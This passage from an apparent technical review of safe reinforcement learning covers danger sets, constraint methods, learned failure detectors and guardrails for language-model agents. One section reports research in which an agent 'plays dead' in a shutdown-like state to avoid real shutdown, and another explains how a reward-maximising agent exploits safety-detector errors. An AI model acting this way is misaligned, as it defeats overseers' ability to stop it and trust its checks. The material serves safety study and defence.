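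and trains the network to match these targets. Earlier methods moved the network's weights in the direction that raises the multipliers of unsafe states, which can change the multipliers of other states by the wrong amounts. The factor $\rho$, which also sets the strength of the quadratic penalty, grows by 1% whenever violations remain too large, up to a limit of 5.

The paper proves convergence to an optimal safe policy, but only if the return is concave and the cost is convex in the policy, and the networks are exact. Problems with neural-network policies don't generally meet these conditions, so the evidence for the method is mainly experimental.

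### Recent comparisons

State-wise constrained policy optimisation, an algorithm from 2023, was an early attempt to limit the cost at each step instead of the total cost. Wachi and colleagues place it among the methods that limit the expected cost at each step, with a guarantee that applies after convergence. Like other limits on a per-step average, this still allows every episode to enter $D$ once.

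The paper on multiplier networks reports tests of its method on eight tasks from Safety-Gymnasium, another benchmark for safe reinforcement learning. Simulated robots had to reach goals, press buttons or move quickly without touching hazards, leaving an area or exceeding a speed limit. Each algorithm trained for four million steps with five random seeds. The seven competing methods included a single multiplier, an earlier multiplier network and a controller designed to damp oscillations. Most used the same underlying learning algorithm, so the differences came largely from how they handled safety.

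The new method had the best combination of return and cost, averaged over the last tenth of training. The earlier network fluctuated strongly during training, and the new method was also less stable without the matching targets. The learned multipliers rose in the area around an obstacle as a robot's speed increased, which makes physical sense because a faster robot needs more room to brake.

The averages scale each task from the worst result to the best, so they rank the algorithms but don't show how many violations remain. The experiments also relaxed the limit on $F$ from zero to 0.1 to avoid excessive caution. With a discount factor of 0.99, this limit allows a starting state to have a 10% chance of an immediate violation, or a certain violation 230 steps later. The paper therefore compares ways of keeping violations low rather than ruling them out.

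Lin and colleagues use neither a budget nor a penalty. A regular controller chooses how to do the task, and an emergency controller chooses how to protect it. The emergency controller tries to maximise

$$\lim_{n \to \infty} \frac{1}{n} \log P(\text{the agent stays outside } D \text{ for } n \text{ steps}).$$

If the agent survives each step with probability 0.999, its survival probability changes at an exponential rate of $\log 0.999$ per step, slightly below zero. A rate of zero, the maximum, means the chance of survival doesn't shrink exponentially over time. The emergency controller is designed for the worst choice the regular controller could make, so safety doesn't depend on the two cooperating. The regular controller then learns to do the task efficiently in a version of the environment that gives more weight to next states with good long-term chances of survival.

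The researchers tested the method on a 5 × 5 grid with three unsafe cells and on a simplified driving task with 169 safe states. They compared it with the reachability-constrained method of Yu and colleagues and with iterative reachability estimation. They trained each method for 150,000 steps on the grid and 300,000 on the driving task, with 100 random seeds, and calculated the probability that each learned policy would reach the goal or enter an unsafe state within 60 decisions.

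The new method's policies had a violation probability of exactly zero in both tasks. The competing methods had high violation probabilities and reached the goal less often.

However, the emergency controller had an action called "Shield" that blocks hazardous moves by keeping the agent where it is. On the grid, a policy that always chooses this action can't enter an unsafe cell. All the methods could use it, but it slowed the agent, which moved in its chosen direction 60% of the time with the shield and 70% without it. The experiment therefore tests whether an algorithm learns to use a safeguard it has been given. The zero also applies only to the finished policies, since the agent still chose a random emergency action 10% of the time during training.

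## Which harms can be written as a set of states?

Cost limits, penalties and the next-state condition can all be based on the same danger set, but this requires that the present state alone determine whether a situation is dangerous. It does for a pit or a wall, but for many other harms it does so only after the designer adds information to the state.

### Harm that depends on the past

Suppose a motor can run above 80 °C for three steps in a row, but a fourth step damages it. Whether a step at 82 °C damages the motor depends on the previous three readings, so this harm can't be written as a set of temperatures. A designer could forbid all temperatures above 80 °C, but this would also rule out short bursts of power that do no harm.

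The repair is to add a counter $k$ to the state:

$$k' = \begin{cases} k + 1 & \text{if } T' > 80 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

The danger set is now $D = \{(T, k) : k \ge 4\}$, and $4 - k$ can serve as the distance to danger. The temperatures 82, 85, 83, 79 and 84 give counter values of 1, 2, 3, 0 and 1, so the motor stays out of $D$. If the fourth reading is 81 instead of 79, the counter reaches 4 and the motor enters $D$.

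Looking ahead works as before. If full cooling lowers the temperature by 5 °C per step, a motor at 88 °C with a counter of 2 cools to 83 °C and then 78 °C, which resets the counter. A motor at 91 °C with the same counter cools to 86 °C and then 81 °C, where the counter reaches 4. The starting state at 91 °C was therefore inevitably unsafe, even though it was outside $D$.

The controller for Geibel and Wysotzki's feed tank also needed a record of the past to predict the next level. The motor's temperature may be perfectly predictable without the counter, but an engineer needs the counter to judge whether that temperature is harmful.

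### Tracking a rule with an automaton

*RECREG* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) uses a general version of this repair. It applies to rules for which every violation occurs within finitely many steps and cannot be undone by later behaviour. If a fixed amount of memory is enough to recognise these violations, an engineer can track the rule with a finite automaton, which consists of a list of internal conditions and a table $\Delta$ that gives the next condition for each current condition and observation. The motor's automaton has five conditions, one for each counter value from 0 to 4, and two possible observations, "hot" and "not hot".

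Let $q$ be the automaton's present condition and $L(s)$ the observation in state $s$. The transition function for the combined state is

$$(s, q) \;\mapsto\; \big(f(s, a),\; \Delta(q, L(f(s, a)))\big),$$

and the danger set contains every pair in which $q$ marks a violation. The probability of ever breaking the rule then equals the probability of reaching one of these pairs, so the earlier methods apply unchanged.

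The policy also needs $q$. Suppose the motor earns reward only while it is hot, so the best plan is to run hot for three steps and cool for one. A deterministic policy that sees only the temperature takes the same action every time the motor is at 84 °C, so it can't count the hot steps. Goodall and Belardinelli point out that such a policy may be less safe than required or earn less reward than it could.

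Each added rule can multiply the number of states, so three separate rules with five conditions each multiply it by up to 125. Some rules also need unlimited memory. For example, a rule that a warehouse robot must never have taken out more parts than it has put in requires a tally of the difference, which has no upper limit. The designer can add the tally to the state as a number, but no finite automaton can track it.

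A rule that depends on time can be written as a set of states only if the state includes the step number. *Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the example of an agent that must not reach an unsafe position within 30 steps. Here $D$ contains every state with an unsafe position and a step number of at most 30.

A task can also have different rules at different stages. Manganaris, Giammarino and Qureshi (2025) handle this in *Automaton Constrained Q-Learning* with one automaton for the whole task. For each stage, their software finds and forbids the observations that would make success impossible, so each stage has its own danger set. They also measure how far the agent is from breaking the current rule, and constrain the smallest value this distance will take in the future. This minimum is close to the safety value, computed for a danger set that changes during the task.

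### Running budgets

Some harm builds up gradually, as when a robot inspects a reactor and every minute adds to its radiation dose. No single minute of exposure is dangerous, but the total dose must stay below a limit.

Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022), in *Sauté RL*, turn such a limit into a next-state condition by adding the remaining budget $z$ to the state and requiring $z_t \ge 0$ at every step. As in the previous section, the agent subtracts each step's cost from the budget and divides the result by the discount factor $\gamma_c$. Suppose the budget is 10 and the robot receives doses of 2, 3, 1 and 5:

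| Step | Dose | Budget left, $\gamma_c = 1$ | Budget left, $\gamma_c = 0.9$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | 10 | 10 |
| 1 | 2 | 8 | 8.89 |
| 2 | 3 | 5 | 6.54 |
| 3 | 1 | 4 | 6.16 |
| 4 | 5 | −1 | 1.29 |

Without a discount, the next-state condition blocks the fourth step. With $\gamma_c = 0.9$, it allows the step, because dividing by 0.9 raises the remaining budget by 11% at each step. A robot would therefore seem to recover just by waiting. That is wrong for radiation or metal fatigue, so for those harms the designer should set $\gamma_c$ to 1 and limit the length of the episode.

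Sootla and colleagues suggest that a policy can learn to treat $z$ as its distance to a violation, and *Effects of Safety State Augmentation on Safe Exploration* (2022) describes it the same way. But $z$ doesn't account for how much of the budget the robot will still need. If the robot has a budget of 2 left and the shortest way out of the reactor would use 3, it is still outside $D$ but can no longer avoid entering it.

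*Sauté RL* penalizes the agent at every step with a negative budget, rather than blocking actions. The penalty is a large fixed number, which only approximates the infinite penalty in the theory, but the method works with almost any learning algorithm. Because the budget is part of the state, a single policy can learn to work with many budgets.

### Should we label trajectories instead?

Chow, Nachum and colleagues (2018), in *A Lyapunov-based Approach to Safe Reinforcement Learning*, thought it more natural to define safety over a whole trajectory than over single state-action pairs. Prashant and Easwaran (2026), in *Scenario Generation for Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Probably Approximately Safe Guarantees*, apply this idea by labelling trajectories, or parts of them, as safe or unsafe. They argue that labels on individual states miss harms that depend on a sequence, such as a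 vehicle exceeding a limit on its average speed over some period.

A danger set can express a rule about average speed over the last ten seconds if the state contains enough history. With ten readings a second, the designer would have to add the previous 99 speeds to the state. This is possible in principle, but computing the persistently safe set on a grid would then be infeasible. The objection is therefore strong in practice, but it doesn't show that the harm has no danger set.

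Labelling trajectories also means that nobody has to write the rule as an automaton, because a person or a program only has to recognise a bad run. However, a label on a finished run comes too late to block the action that made it bad, and Prashant and Easwaran's method still relies on states. It uses the labelled trajectories to estimate how likely each state is to lead to a violation, then fits barrier functions over the states. If a state contains only the present speed, 28 m/s will appear in both safe and unsafe runs, so the method can estimate the probability that this state leads to a violation but can't classify it as definitely safe or unsafe.

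### Danger that moves

If the braking car follows a cyclist instead of approaching a wall, the cyclist's position and speed must be in the state, and the car has to predict what the cyclist will do. Let $u$ stand for the cyclist's next move. The cautious version of the next-state condition is

$$d(f(s, a, u)) > 0 \quad \text{for every possible } u.$$

Suppose the car is 12 m behind the cyclist and moving at 6 m/s, while the cyclist is riding at 4 m/s. If the car coasts and the cyclist keeps going, the gap shrinks to 10 m in one second, which leaves the car enough room to stop. If the cyclist stops instantly, the gap shrinks to 6 m, which is too short for the car to stop, so the car may coast only if the designer assumes the cyclist won't stop suddenly.

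Ruling out too few of the things others might do can also make an agent too cautious. Any pedestrian on the pavement could step into the road, and a car that allowed for this at every moment could hardly drive down a street. Designers therefore assume limits on what others will do, and the safety guarantee holds only while others stay within them. Passive motion safety requires only that the robot be at rest if a collision happens, which is a weaker guarantee but needs fewer assumptions about others.

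Some dangers change on a known schedule, so the designer can handle them without such assumptions. Wachi and colleagues mention a speed limit that changes during a drive. The designer can handle this by adding the time or the position on the road to the state.

### Danger that the agent can't see

If the agent doesn't know its exact state, it can keep a set $S_{\text{possible}}$ of all the states that fit its observations so far. An action is allowed only if it is safe in all of them:

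$$d(f(s, a)) > 0 \quad \text{for every } s \in S_{\text{possible}}.$$

Suppose the robot on the pit grid loses its position sensor and knows only that it is in (2, 1) or (3, 2). Left, up and down are allowed in the first cell, and left, right and up in the second, so only left and up are allowed in both. Moving down would reveal which cell the robot is in, because it would bump into the wall from (2, 1) or fall into the pit from (3, 2). The robot can find out safely by moving up twice, because the second move hits the top wall only if it started in (3, 2).

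Sometimes no action is safe in every state the agent might be in. A car may have to brake if there is an obstacle ahead and keep going if there is a lorry close behind. If it can't tell which is the case, the condition rejects both actions, so the car has to look earlier, while it still has a safe action.

According to Goodall and Belardinelli, earlier work can guarantee safety when states are partly hidden if the designer knows which transitions are possible. But these guarantees don't cover possibilities that the designer has left out. In work by He and colleagues, a robot in a dim corridor hit objects that its network hadn't detected. The condition above would have prevented these collisions only if the set of possible states had included undetected objects, and a robot that expected such objects everywhere could not have moved.

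### Harm by degree

A danger set $D$ does not distinguish a scratch from a death. If a designer puts both in $D$, the agent may become far too cautious about scratches, and once a scratch is unavoidable, the condition gives no basis for choosing one action over another.

Nested sets solve this. Let $D_1$ contain every state in which the braking car touches the wall, and let $D_2$, a subset of $D_1$, contain those in which it touches the wall at more than 3 m/s. From (5, 6), the car can no longer avoid $D_1$, but full braking still keeps it out of $D_2$. The agent can apply the condition to $D_1$ when it can be met and to $D_2$ otherwise. The probability of entering each set can also have a different limit, for example a small chance per episode for $D_1$ and zero for $D_2$.

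Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker (2024), in *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning*, similarly object that total costs treat rare severe violations and frequent mild ones alike. They measure severity by the longest run of consecutive unsafe steps, divided by the length of the episode. In their illustration, two trajectories have similar total costs, but one spends eight steps in a row in the forbidden zone and the other at most three.

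Measuring the length of excursions can reverse a ranking based on average cost. In one simulated task with a cost limit of 5, an algorithm called SAC-Lag finished training with an average cost of 3.3 per episode, against 9.4 for TRPO-Lag. But SAC-Lag had longer excursions in the last third of training. In the worst tenth of cases, they filled 43% of an episode, compared with 22% for TRPO-Lag. These averages come from only three random seeds.

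Eckel and colleagues use the measure to compare algorithms, but a designer could turn it into a constraint with a counter like the motor's. Duration is only a rough guide to severity, though, because a fatal collision can happen in a single step.

### Duties to achieve something

A robot that pushes against the outer wall of the pit grid forever satisfies the next-state condition. Only the reward favors moving to the goal. At −1 per move and $\gamma = 0.9$, pushing against the wall has a return of −10, while the detour to the goal has a return of about 29.4. Something similar happened with a real algorithm, when Goodall's shielded hopping robot stayed upright in every episode but never learned to move forward.

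The rule "the robot must eventually reach the goal" can't be written as a set of dangerous states $D$. After any finite number of steps without success, the robot might still get there, so it never breaks the rule at a definite step, and there is no state to put in $D$. Computer scientists call such a requirement a liveness property. A safety property instead requires that something never happen, and every violation of it occurs at a definite step. Every rule in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about time, combines a safety part and a liveness part. Manganaris and colleagues use this fact in an algorithm that enforces the safety part as a constraint and turns the liveness part into a series of subgoals with rewards.

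A deadline turns a liveness property into a safety property. If the robot must reach the goal within five moves, the designer adds a clock to the state and includes in $D$ every state where five moves have passed without the robot reaching the goal. The detour takes exactly five moves, so the robot can meet this deadline. With a deadline of four moves, the starting state is inevitably unsafe, because only the route through the pit is short enough.

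### Shutdown as the safe set

Gunter, Liokumovich and Krakovna (2024), in *Quantifying Stability of Non-Power-Seeking in Artificial Agents*, apply sets of states to power-seeking by AI systems, a harm that has no location. They reason that a power-seeking system will almost always avoid being shut down, because it has no power once it can't act. If a system doesn't resist shutdown, people can stop it when they notice bad behaviour.

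Gunter and colleagues' model specifies the safe states instead of the dangerous ones. The agent can't leave a safe state once it has entered it, for instance because it has switched itself off or permanently handed control to humans. The agent counts as safe if it reaches such a state with probability one after finitely many steps. The next-state condition can't express this requirement, because the agent must eventually reach a safe state. The model also allows the designer to count only shutdowns within five minutes, and with that deadline an ordinary set of dangerous states would be enough to express the requirement.

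One theorem addresses whether an agent that shuts down in testing will still do so in a slightly different environment. Suppose every policy within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible return is expected to reach a safe state within $N$ steps. Then in a sufficiently similar environment, every policy within $\varepsilon/2$ of the best return is expected to reach a safe state within $N + 1$ steps.

The proof requires that no other state closely resemble a safe one. Otherwise the agent may "play dead" by entering a state that looks like shutdown, waiting there and later becoming active again. If it has a 0.1% chance of leaving at each step, it will look switched off for about 1,000 steps on average. Gunter and colleagues show that an arbitrarily small change to the environment can add such a state, and that nearly optimal policies then never shut down.

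They acknowledge that an agent that meets the definition may still do harm or resist shutdown for a while before it finally stops. A designer could also make any system "safe" by giving it a small chance of shutting down at every step, which would not solve the problem. An agent that always shuts down immediately is fairly safe but useless. To rule out harm before shutdown, the designer would still need a danger set for those earlier states.

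### Counting dangers in a plan

*Using large language models for embodied planning introduces systematic safety risks* (Zhang, Qu and colleagues, 2026) uses a danger counter to test language models as robot planners. In one task, a robot has to put down a knife while a child is near the table. Leaving it on the table achieves the goal but is dangerous, while putting it in a drawer is safe.

Each dangerous action $a$ has a condition and an increment $w_a$. If the robot takes the action in a state that meets the condition, the counter $k$ increases by $w_a$. A plan is safe if it achieves the goal and the final counter is at most $k_{\max}$. In the benchmark, the counter starts at zero and $k_{\max} = 0$, so a plan fails if it triggers even one danger.

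The increments could also express severity, and a negative increment could represent a repair, such as cleaning up a spill. But then the designer should check the counter after every step. A plan that leaves the knife within the child's reach and later puts it away could end with a counter of zero, although the child might have picked up the knife in between.

The models are given facts, such as that a child is near the table, but not which actions count as dangerous. Zhang and colleagues tested 23 models on 1,044 of the harder tasks, out of 12,279 in total. They queried the commercial models in November 2025, so newer ones may do better. Gemini 3 Pro Preview failed to produce a workable plan in only 0.4% of tasks, but just over 28% of its plans were dangerous. At its highest reasoning setting, GPT-5 produced safe plans in 81.4% of the cases where its plan was workable, compared with 48.2%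 for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

The share of workable plans ranged from 0.4% to 99.3% among the 18 open-source models, which had 3 to 671 billion parameters. To separate caution from planning skill, Zhang and colleagues also checked whether a plan would trigger a danger if all its actions could be carried out. The models scored between 38% and 57% on this measure. A tenfold increase in size added about 27 percentage points to the share of workable plans but only 4.5 points to this score.

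The flat trend calls for some caution, because this second test passes empty plans and skips any action that doesn't exist in the task. A small model may therefore get credit for plans that do nothing. Llama 3.2 with 3 billion parameters scored 41.4%, although only 0.5% of its plans worked. Zhang and colleagues inspected 50 plans by hand and agreed with the test every time, but the sample is small. The result for the strongest planners doesn't depend on this test, since nearly all their plans worked and many were still dangerous.

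The benchmark also includes social harms, such as a delivery robot interrupting a church service. In a symbolic task, this is as easy to write down as a collision, because "a service is in progress" can be one of the facts in the state, but a real robot has no sensor for that fact. Social harms made up 15.7% of the tasks in which the models most easily avoided danger and 42.5% of the tasks in which they had the most difficulty, even though plans for the social-harm tasks were shorter on average.

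## Where does the danger set come from, and what if it is wrong?

For every harm in $D$, someone has to write down which states are dangerous or collect examples from which software can learn to recognise them. The next-state condition has the same form in both cases, but the likely mistakes differ.

### Sets written by hand

The danger set $D$ is easiest to specify when it is geometric. If a robot has to stay more than 0.5 m from the centre of a pillar, $D$ contains all positions with $x^2 + y^2 \le 0.25$, measured in metres from that centre. Anyone can check this with a tape measure. Engineering limits are similar, because a motor's maximum temperature can be copied from its data sheet.

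A handwritten set contains only the dangers its author thought of. Low and Kumar (2025), in *TRACES*, point out that specifying constraints means anticipating every unsafe behaviour. Some harms are easy to recognise but very hard to express as a formula. In *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025) give the example of sweets spilling from an open bag. They say it would be extremely difficult to write down which states are failures, even with full information about the bag and its contents. In such cases, people can label examples instead.

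### Labels without visits

If people label only the states that an agent visits, the robot on the pit grid has to fall into the pit before anyone can label it. DeepMind's *Learning human objectives by evaluating hypothetical behaviours* (2019) describes ReQueST, an early method for avoiding this, in which a person judges behaviour that has never happened.

ReQueST needs a model of the environment, which software can learn from random actions or safe demonstrations. It uses the model to generate hypothetical trajectories, a person gives each step a reward, and a neural network learns to predict these rewards. The method searches for trajectories of four kinds:

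- trajectories on which several reward networks disagree, because a label there is most informative
- trajectories with the highest predicted reward, which can expose states that the network wrongly rates as good
- trajectories with the lowest predicted reward, which add likely dangers to the data
- trajectories unlike the earlier ones, which cover more of the environment

An agent acts in the real environment only once the person is satisfied with the predictions.

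In a two-dimensional navigation test, training episodes started in one corner and test episodes in the opposite corner, near a trap. Methods that collected labels from the agent's own behaviour found the goal quickly but never learned about it. ReQueST generated states in and around the trap, and its agent never crashed.

Simulated users gave all the labels in these tests. A person can label only the dangers that the model generates, and a model trained without any spills may never generate a convincing spill. DeepMind acknowledges that a good model can be hard to obtain when the environment is complex and the agent sees only images.

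### One label for a whole run

Labelling every step takes a lot of time. Low and Kumar ask only whether a whole trajectory, or a part of one, was safe. Their method, TraCeS, then has to work out which steps were to blame, without knowing the cost of any step or the total budget. It gives each step a score $p_t$ between 0 and 1 and multiplies the scores:

$$\hat{P}(\text{safe}) = p_0\, p_1 \cdots p_{T-1}.$$

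Training adjusts the scores so that their product is high for safe runs and low for unsafe ones. For example, scores of 0.99, 0.98 and 0.20 give a product of about 0.19, which is low mostly because of the third step. No score exceeds 1, so later good behaviour can't make up for earlier harm. Each score also depends on a learned summary of the run so far, which has the same role as the counters and remaining budgets in the previous section.

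The policy must keep the expected discounted sum of $\log p_t$ at least $\log 0.9$. Without the discount, this would keep the average estimated probability of safety at least 90%, because the average of a logarithm never exceeds the logarithm of the average. The discount weakens the constraint, as it does with a cost limit, because later harm counts for less.

Low and Kumar tested TraCeS on 12 simulated control tasks, in which a run counted as safe if its total cost was at most 25. TraCeS kept its average cost within this limit in all 12. In the eight tasks of the main comparison, it used between 2,749 and 5,830 labelled trajectories on average. PPO-Lagrangian, which received the true costs and budget, earned more reward in seven of these eight tasks but exceeded the limit in three.

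A script with access to the true costs produced the labels, so they were more consistent than human labels would be. The inferred blame scores peaked around the step where the total cost reached 25, so they mainly show when a run became unacceptable. A designer can't simply read a list of dangerous states from them.

### Constraints learned from text

Chua, Wang and Yao (2025), in *Learning Natural Language Constraints for Safe Reinforcement Learning of Language Agents*, propose learning constraints from examples of good and bad text, such as a correct answer and an insulting one. Their experiment is much simpler. An agent moves across a 5 × 5 grid, with its current room given in a sentence. One cell is dangerous, and a second becomes dangerous during training.

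The training target is 0 for every state-action pair in a safe run and 1 for every pair in an unsafe run, so harmless early steps of an unsafe run get the same target as the step into danger. The learned function rated some harmless actions as slightly dangerous and did not consistently give high ratings to the dangerous ones.

A version built on DistilBERT, a small language model, had no violations before or after the change, but it reached the goal safely in only 20% of episodes. The standard deviation of that rate over ten trials was 40 percentage points, which is what we would see if the agent always succeeded in two trials and never in the other eight. A version with a handwritten constraint reached the goal safely in 90% of episodes and averaged 0.08 violations per episode before the change and 0.04 after it.

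Zero violations is weak evidence that the agent learned the right constraint, because an agent that never gets near the danger also has none. The experiment also doesn't test whether software can turn a rule such as "do not reveal private data" into a reliable danger set, because the learned constraint only rates moves on a grid.

### Failure detectors in a world model

A robot that sees through cameras doesn't receive a list of positions and speeds, but a world model can provide a substitute. Its encoder compresses images and other sensor readings into a list of numbers called the latent state $z$. Another part of the model predicts the next latent state from $z$ and the action.

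Nakamura and colleagues train a classifier to output positive numbers for latent states from safe images and negative numbers for those from failures. They use this output in place of the distance to danger. They then learn a safety value from trajectories generated by the world model, so the robot doesn't need to cause further accidents. Before each action, their latent safety filter predicts the next latent state and checks whether that state's safety value exceeds a threshold. If it doesn't, a safety policy takes over.

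The filter was first tested on a simulated car, for which the correct answer could also be computed on a grid. It wrongly rated 0.3% of states as safe and 2.1% as unsafe. A learned filter with access to the car's exact state and dynamics wrongly rated 1.1% as safe and 0.8% as unsafe, so working from images reduced overall accuracy only slightly.

In another simulation, a robot arm had to lift a block from between two others without knocking them over. The arm could touch and tilt the other blocks, so a rule against collisions would have been too strict. Over 50 runs, the filter reduced the share with a fallen block from 36% to 20%. With or without it, all the other runs were safe successes. In one failed run, the safety value was already negative at step 14, but the classifier detected the failure only at step 28, when the blocks had fallen.

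For the bag of sweets, the researchers recorded 1,300 trajectories, including 150 demonstrations with spills, and labelled the images by hand. A policy trained on unsafe demonstrations often spilled about 85% of the bag. With the filter, it still spilled sweets in some runs, but less than 5% of the bag in all but one of them.

The failure set in this method is fixed during training. *AnySafe* (2025) instead lets an operator specify a failure at run time with an example image. The failure set then contains the latent states that are similar enough to the image, as judged by a calibrated threshold. This avoids retraining for each new constraint, but it works only if states close together in the latent space are similarly dangerous.

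Nakamura and colleagues caution that a robot can only try to avoid failure "in its representation of the world". When they left all right turns out of the training data, the filter rated a state as unsafe if only a right turn could prevent a collision. In *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (2025), a world model with no data on a robot entering the failure set predicted that the robot would teleport from there to a safe state. Missing data can therefore make a filter either too cautious or not cautious enough.

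### Dangers that the encoder leaves out

Even a perfect classifier can't separate two situations that have the same latent state. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (Mootz, Amani and Akhavian, 2026) measures how many safe actions a filter must refuse for this reason. It groups similar latent states and actions into cells and calculates the fraction of safe examples that share a cell with a dangerous one. If one cell contains 90 safe examples and another contains 10 safe examples and one dangerous one, the fraction is 10%. A filter that makes one decision per cell must reject those 10 safe examples to reject the dangerous one.

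One experiment compared three encoders in a simulated maze where a ball had to avoid walls and a block. The block was visible only in the camera images, while other sensors gave the ball's position and velocity. The first encoder came from the planner's world model, the second came from a similar model with safety labels added to its training, and the third was trained separately on safety labels alone.

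For each encoder, they trained a classifier to score how dangerous an action is. They set the classifier's threshold by conformal calibration on 598 dangerous actions held out of training, so that the filter has at most a 2% chance of accepting a new dangerous action drawn from the same distribution as the 598.

| Encoder | Dangerous actions accepted | Block dangers accepted | Safe actions refused | Goals reached |
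|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planner's encoder | 1.8% | 15.3% | 30.2% | 39% |
| Planner's encoder with safety labels | 2.1% | 11.6% | 31.8% | 32% |
| Separate safety encoder | 2.1% | 2.9% | 16.1% | 72% |

All three filters missed about 2% of dangerous actions overall, but the filter on the planner's encoder missed 15.3% of those caused by the block. That encoder had almost completely discarded the block's position. A low overall miss rate can therefore hide a high miss rate for one type of danger, so engineers should test each type separately.

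With the separate encoder's filter, the planner reached as many goals as it did without a filter, and the share of episodes that ended in a collision with the block fell from 11% to 1%. These results come from one environment and one world model.

### Guardrails for language-model agents

Pandya, Bland and colleagues (2025), in *From Refusal to Recovery*, apply the same approach to agents built on language models. Most guardrails for such systems classify a piece of text as harmful and block it. Pandya and colleagues argue that what matters is the effect of the output on the world, and that refusing to act can itself be dangerous. A car that is heading for an obstacle needs a steering command. Their guardrail, ReGuard, therefore replaces an unsafe action with a safer one. They tested it in three simulated settings:

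| Part of the formulation | Driving a car | Online shopping | Advising a driver |
|---|---|---|---|
| State | The car's position and heading | The cart and the number of changes left | The car, and how the driver responds to advice |
| What the agent receives | A text description of the road | A text version of the web page | A text description of the road |
| Action | A letter for left, straight or right | The number of an element to click | A sentence of advice |
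| Transition | The car moves | The shop updates the cart | The driver reacts and the car moves |
| Distance to danger | Distance to the nearest obstacle or road edge | The $50 budget minus the cart total | Distance to the nearest obstacle or road edge |

The agent's latent state is an encoding of its recent observations and actions. The latent safe set is the persistently safe set defined on these latent states.

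To approximate it, Pandya and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.2, a language model with one billion parameters, to estimate the discounted safety value of each possible output. A language model writes one token, or piece of text, at a time, so the method treats each token as an action. The distance to danger changes only when the message is complete and the simulator carries out the action it describes. For the driving tasks, the value also accounts for whether the car can reach the goal.

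When ReGuard drove the car by itself, it reached the goal in 77.3% of runs and failed in 18.8%. A controller with access to the exact state reached it in 85.2% and failed in 13.2%. GPT-5, at its minimal reasoning setting and without training for the task, reached the goal in 39.5% of runs. As a monitor, ReGuard often underestimated the danger, flagging only 56% of the actions from which its own recovery policy failed to save the car.

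The guardrail used for comparison, which was trained only on the immediate result of the next action, had the problem of the braking car again. It often detected danger too late for even a good recovery policy to raise the success rate much. ReGuard had the highest success rate with each of the three driving agents it protected, although it was trained with only one base model.

In the shopping task, the agent could remove at most five items before checkout. ReGuard kept the total within budget for seven of eight starting carts, as did GPT-4o without special training. The small Llama models did so for four or five. Eight carts are too few to distinguish the better systems.

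In the advice task, another language model played the driver. ReGuard reduced failures from 54.7% to 25.4% with an ordinary driver, and from 67.8% to 57.1% with one who followed only urgent advice. ReGuard's prompt included the correct steering direction, so this experiment tested how well it could persuade the driver. The danger set contained only collisions and leaving the road, so nothing in it discouraged exaggeration.

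Several assumptions are less likely to hold for language-model agents than for robots. A robot's motion follows physical laws that an engineer can often model, whereas a website can change overnight and people respond to the same sentence in different ways. Pandya and colleagues say that their method needs a simulator with reliable information about outcomes, which many language-model tasks don't have. Changing one word can also change an outcome completely, so the Lipschitz bounds that justified margins for robots have no obvious equivalent for text.

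The distance to danger is also harder to define. A cart total is simple to measure, but it is unclear how far a conversation is from revealing a secret or misleading someone. Pandya and colleagues call specifying safety for AI systems an open area of research and don't claim a formal guarantee.

### Two kinds of error

Let $\hat{D}$ be the danger set that the designer uses and $D$ the set of states that are actually dangerous. If $\hat{D}$ contains all of $D$, an agent that stays out of $\hat{D}$ also stays out of $D$. If $\hat{D}$ omits a dangerous state, the agent can enter that state without violating the constraint.

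Suppose the pit grid has a second pit at (3, 2) that the designer overlooked. Every five-move route around the known pit goes through this cell, so a robot following the best policy under $\hat{D}$ drives into the second pit in every episode. The proof that the agent stays out of $\hat{D}$ is still correct, but it doesn't rule out these falls because $\hat{D}$ doesn't include the second pit.

Now suppose there is no second pit, but the designer has added (3, 2) to $\hat{D}$ by mistake. The robot must take a seven-move route along the top row, and its return falls from about 29.4 to 21.9. If the designer adds (4, 2) instead, the robot can't reach the goal at all, because the only other way in is through the pit. It can still stay safe by pushing against a wall, but some machines have no such option. When the designer of the braking car also counted standing still as dangerous, the car had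 no persistently safe state left.

Adding harmless states to the danger set is therefore usually the less serious error, but only while the agent still has a safe action. If the safeguard rules out every action, the designer or operator may switch it off.

A safety margin can reliably cover errors in a learned distance to the danger set only if we know how large those errors can be. A low error rate doesn't limit their size. A detector that is wrong about 0.3% of states may be wrong by any amount in those states, and the agent might visit them all the time.

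### How an optimiser finds the errors

An agent that maximises reward doesn't choose its actions at random. Suppose it compares 1,000 plans, 100 of which are dangerous shortcuts with a higher reward than any safe plan. A detector recognises 99% of dangerous plans, with independent errors. If the agent picked a plan at random and then checked it, the chance that the plan was dangerous and passed would be 0.1%. But if it picks the plan with the highest reward among all those that pass, it chooses a dangerous one whenever the detector has missed at least one of the 100. The probability of this is

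$$1 - 0.99^{100} \approx 63\%.$$

Bringing it down to 1% would require a detector that misses only about one dangerous plan in 10,000. The problem gets worse as the agent compares more plans. It depends on dangerous plans being more rewarding, but if they were less rewarding, the agent would have little need for a constraint.

The 2% limit that Mootz and colleagues calibrated applies only to dangerous actions like those in their recorded data, which came from random behaviour. They leave the extension to a planner's proposed actions for future work.

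A safety policy can exploit errors too, because it selects the action with the highest predicted safety. *Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models* (2026) explains that unfamiliar actions can lead a world model to predict impossible transitions, which makes the safety policy overestimate its safety. The paper therefore counts uncertainty as a form of danger, following *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, which compares the predictions of several models and treats a latent state as unsafe if they differ too much.

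*When World Models Lie* (2026) adjusts the filter while the robot operates. It compares each predicted latent state with the one inferred from the next observation, and uses the errors to estimate a set of possible latent states. The filter then uses the lowest safety value in that set, so it restricts the robot more after large prediction errors than after small ones.

These methods help with unfamiliar states and wrong predictions, but they don't correct a mistake that all the labels share. If nobody labelled broken glass as dangerous, several models can all classify a floor covered in it as safe, and the world model can predict that floor accurately. Someone has to look at what the agent does and notice the omission. ReQueST helps by searching for trajectories with a high predicted reward, which shows a person some of the likely mistakes before the agent acts on them.

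### Is a danger set just part of the objective?

We can write the constrained problem without a separate constraint by changing the reward:

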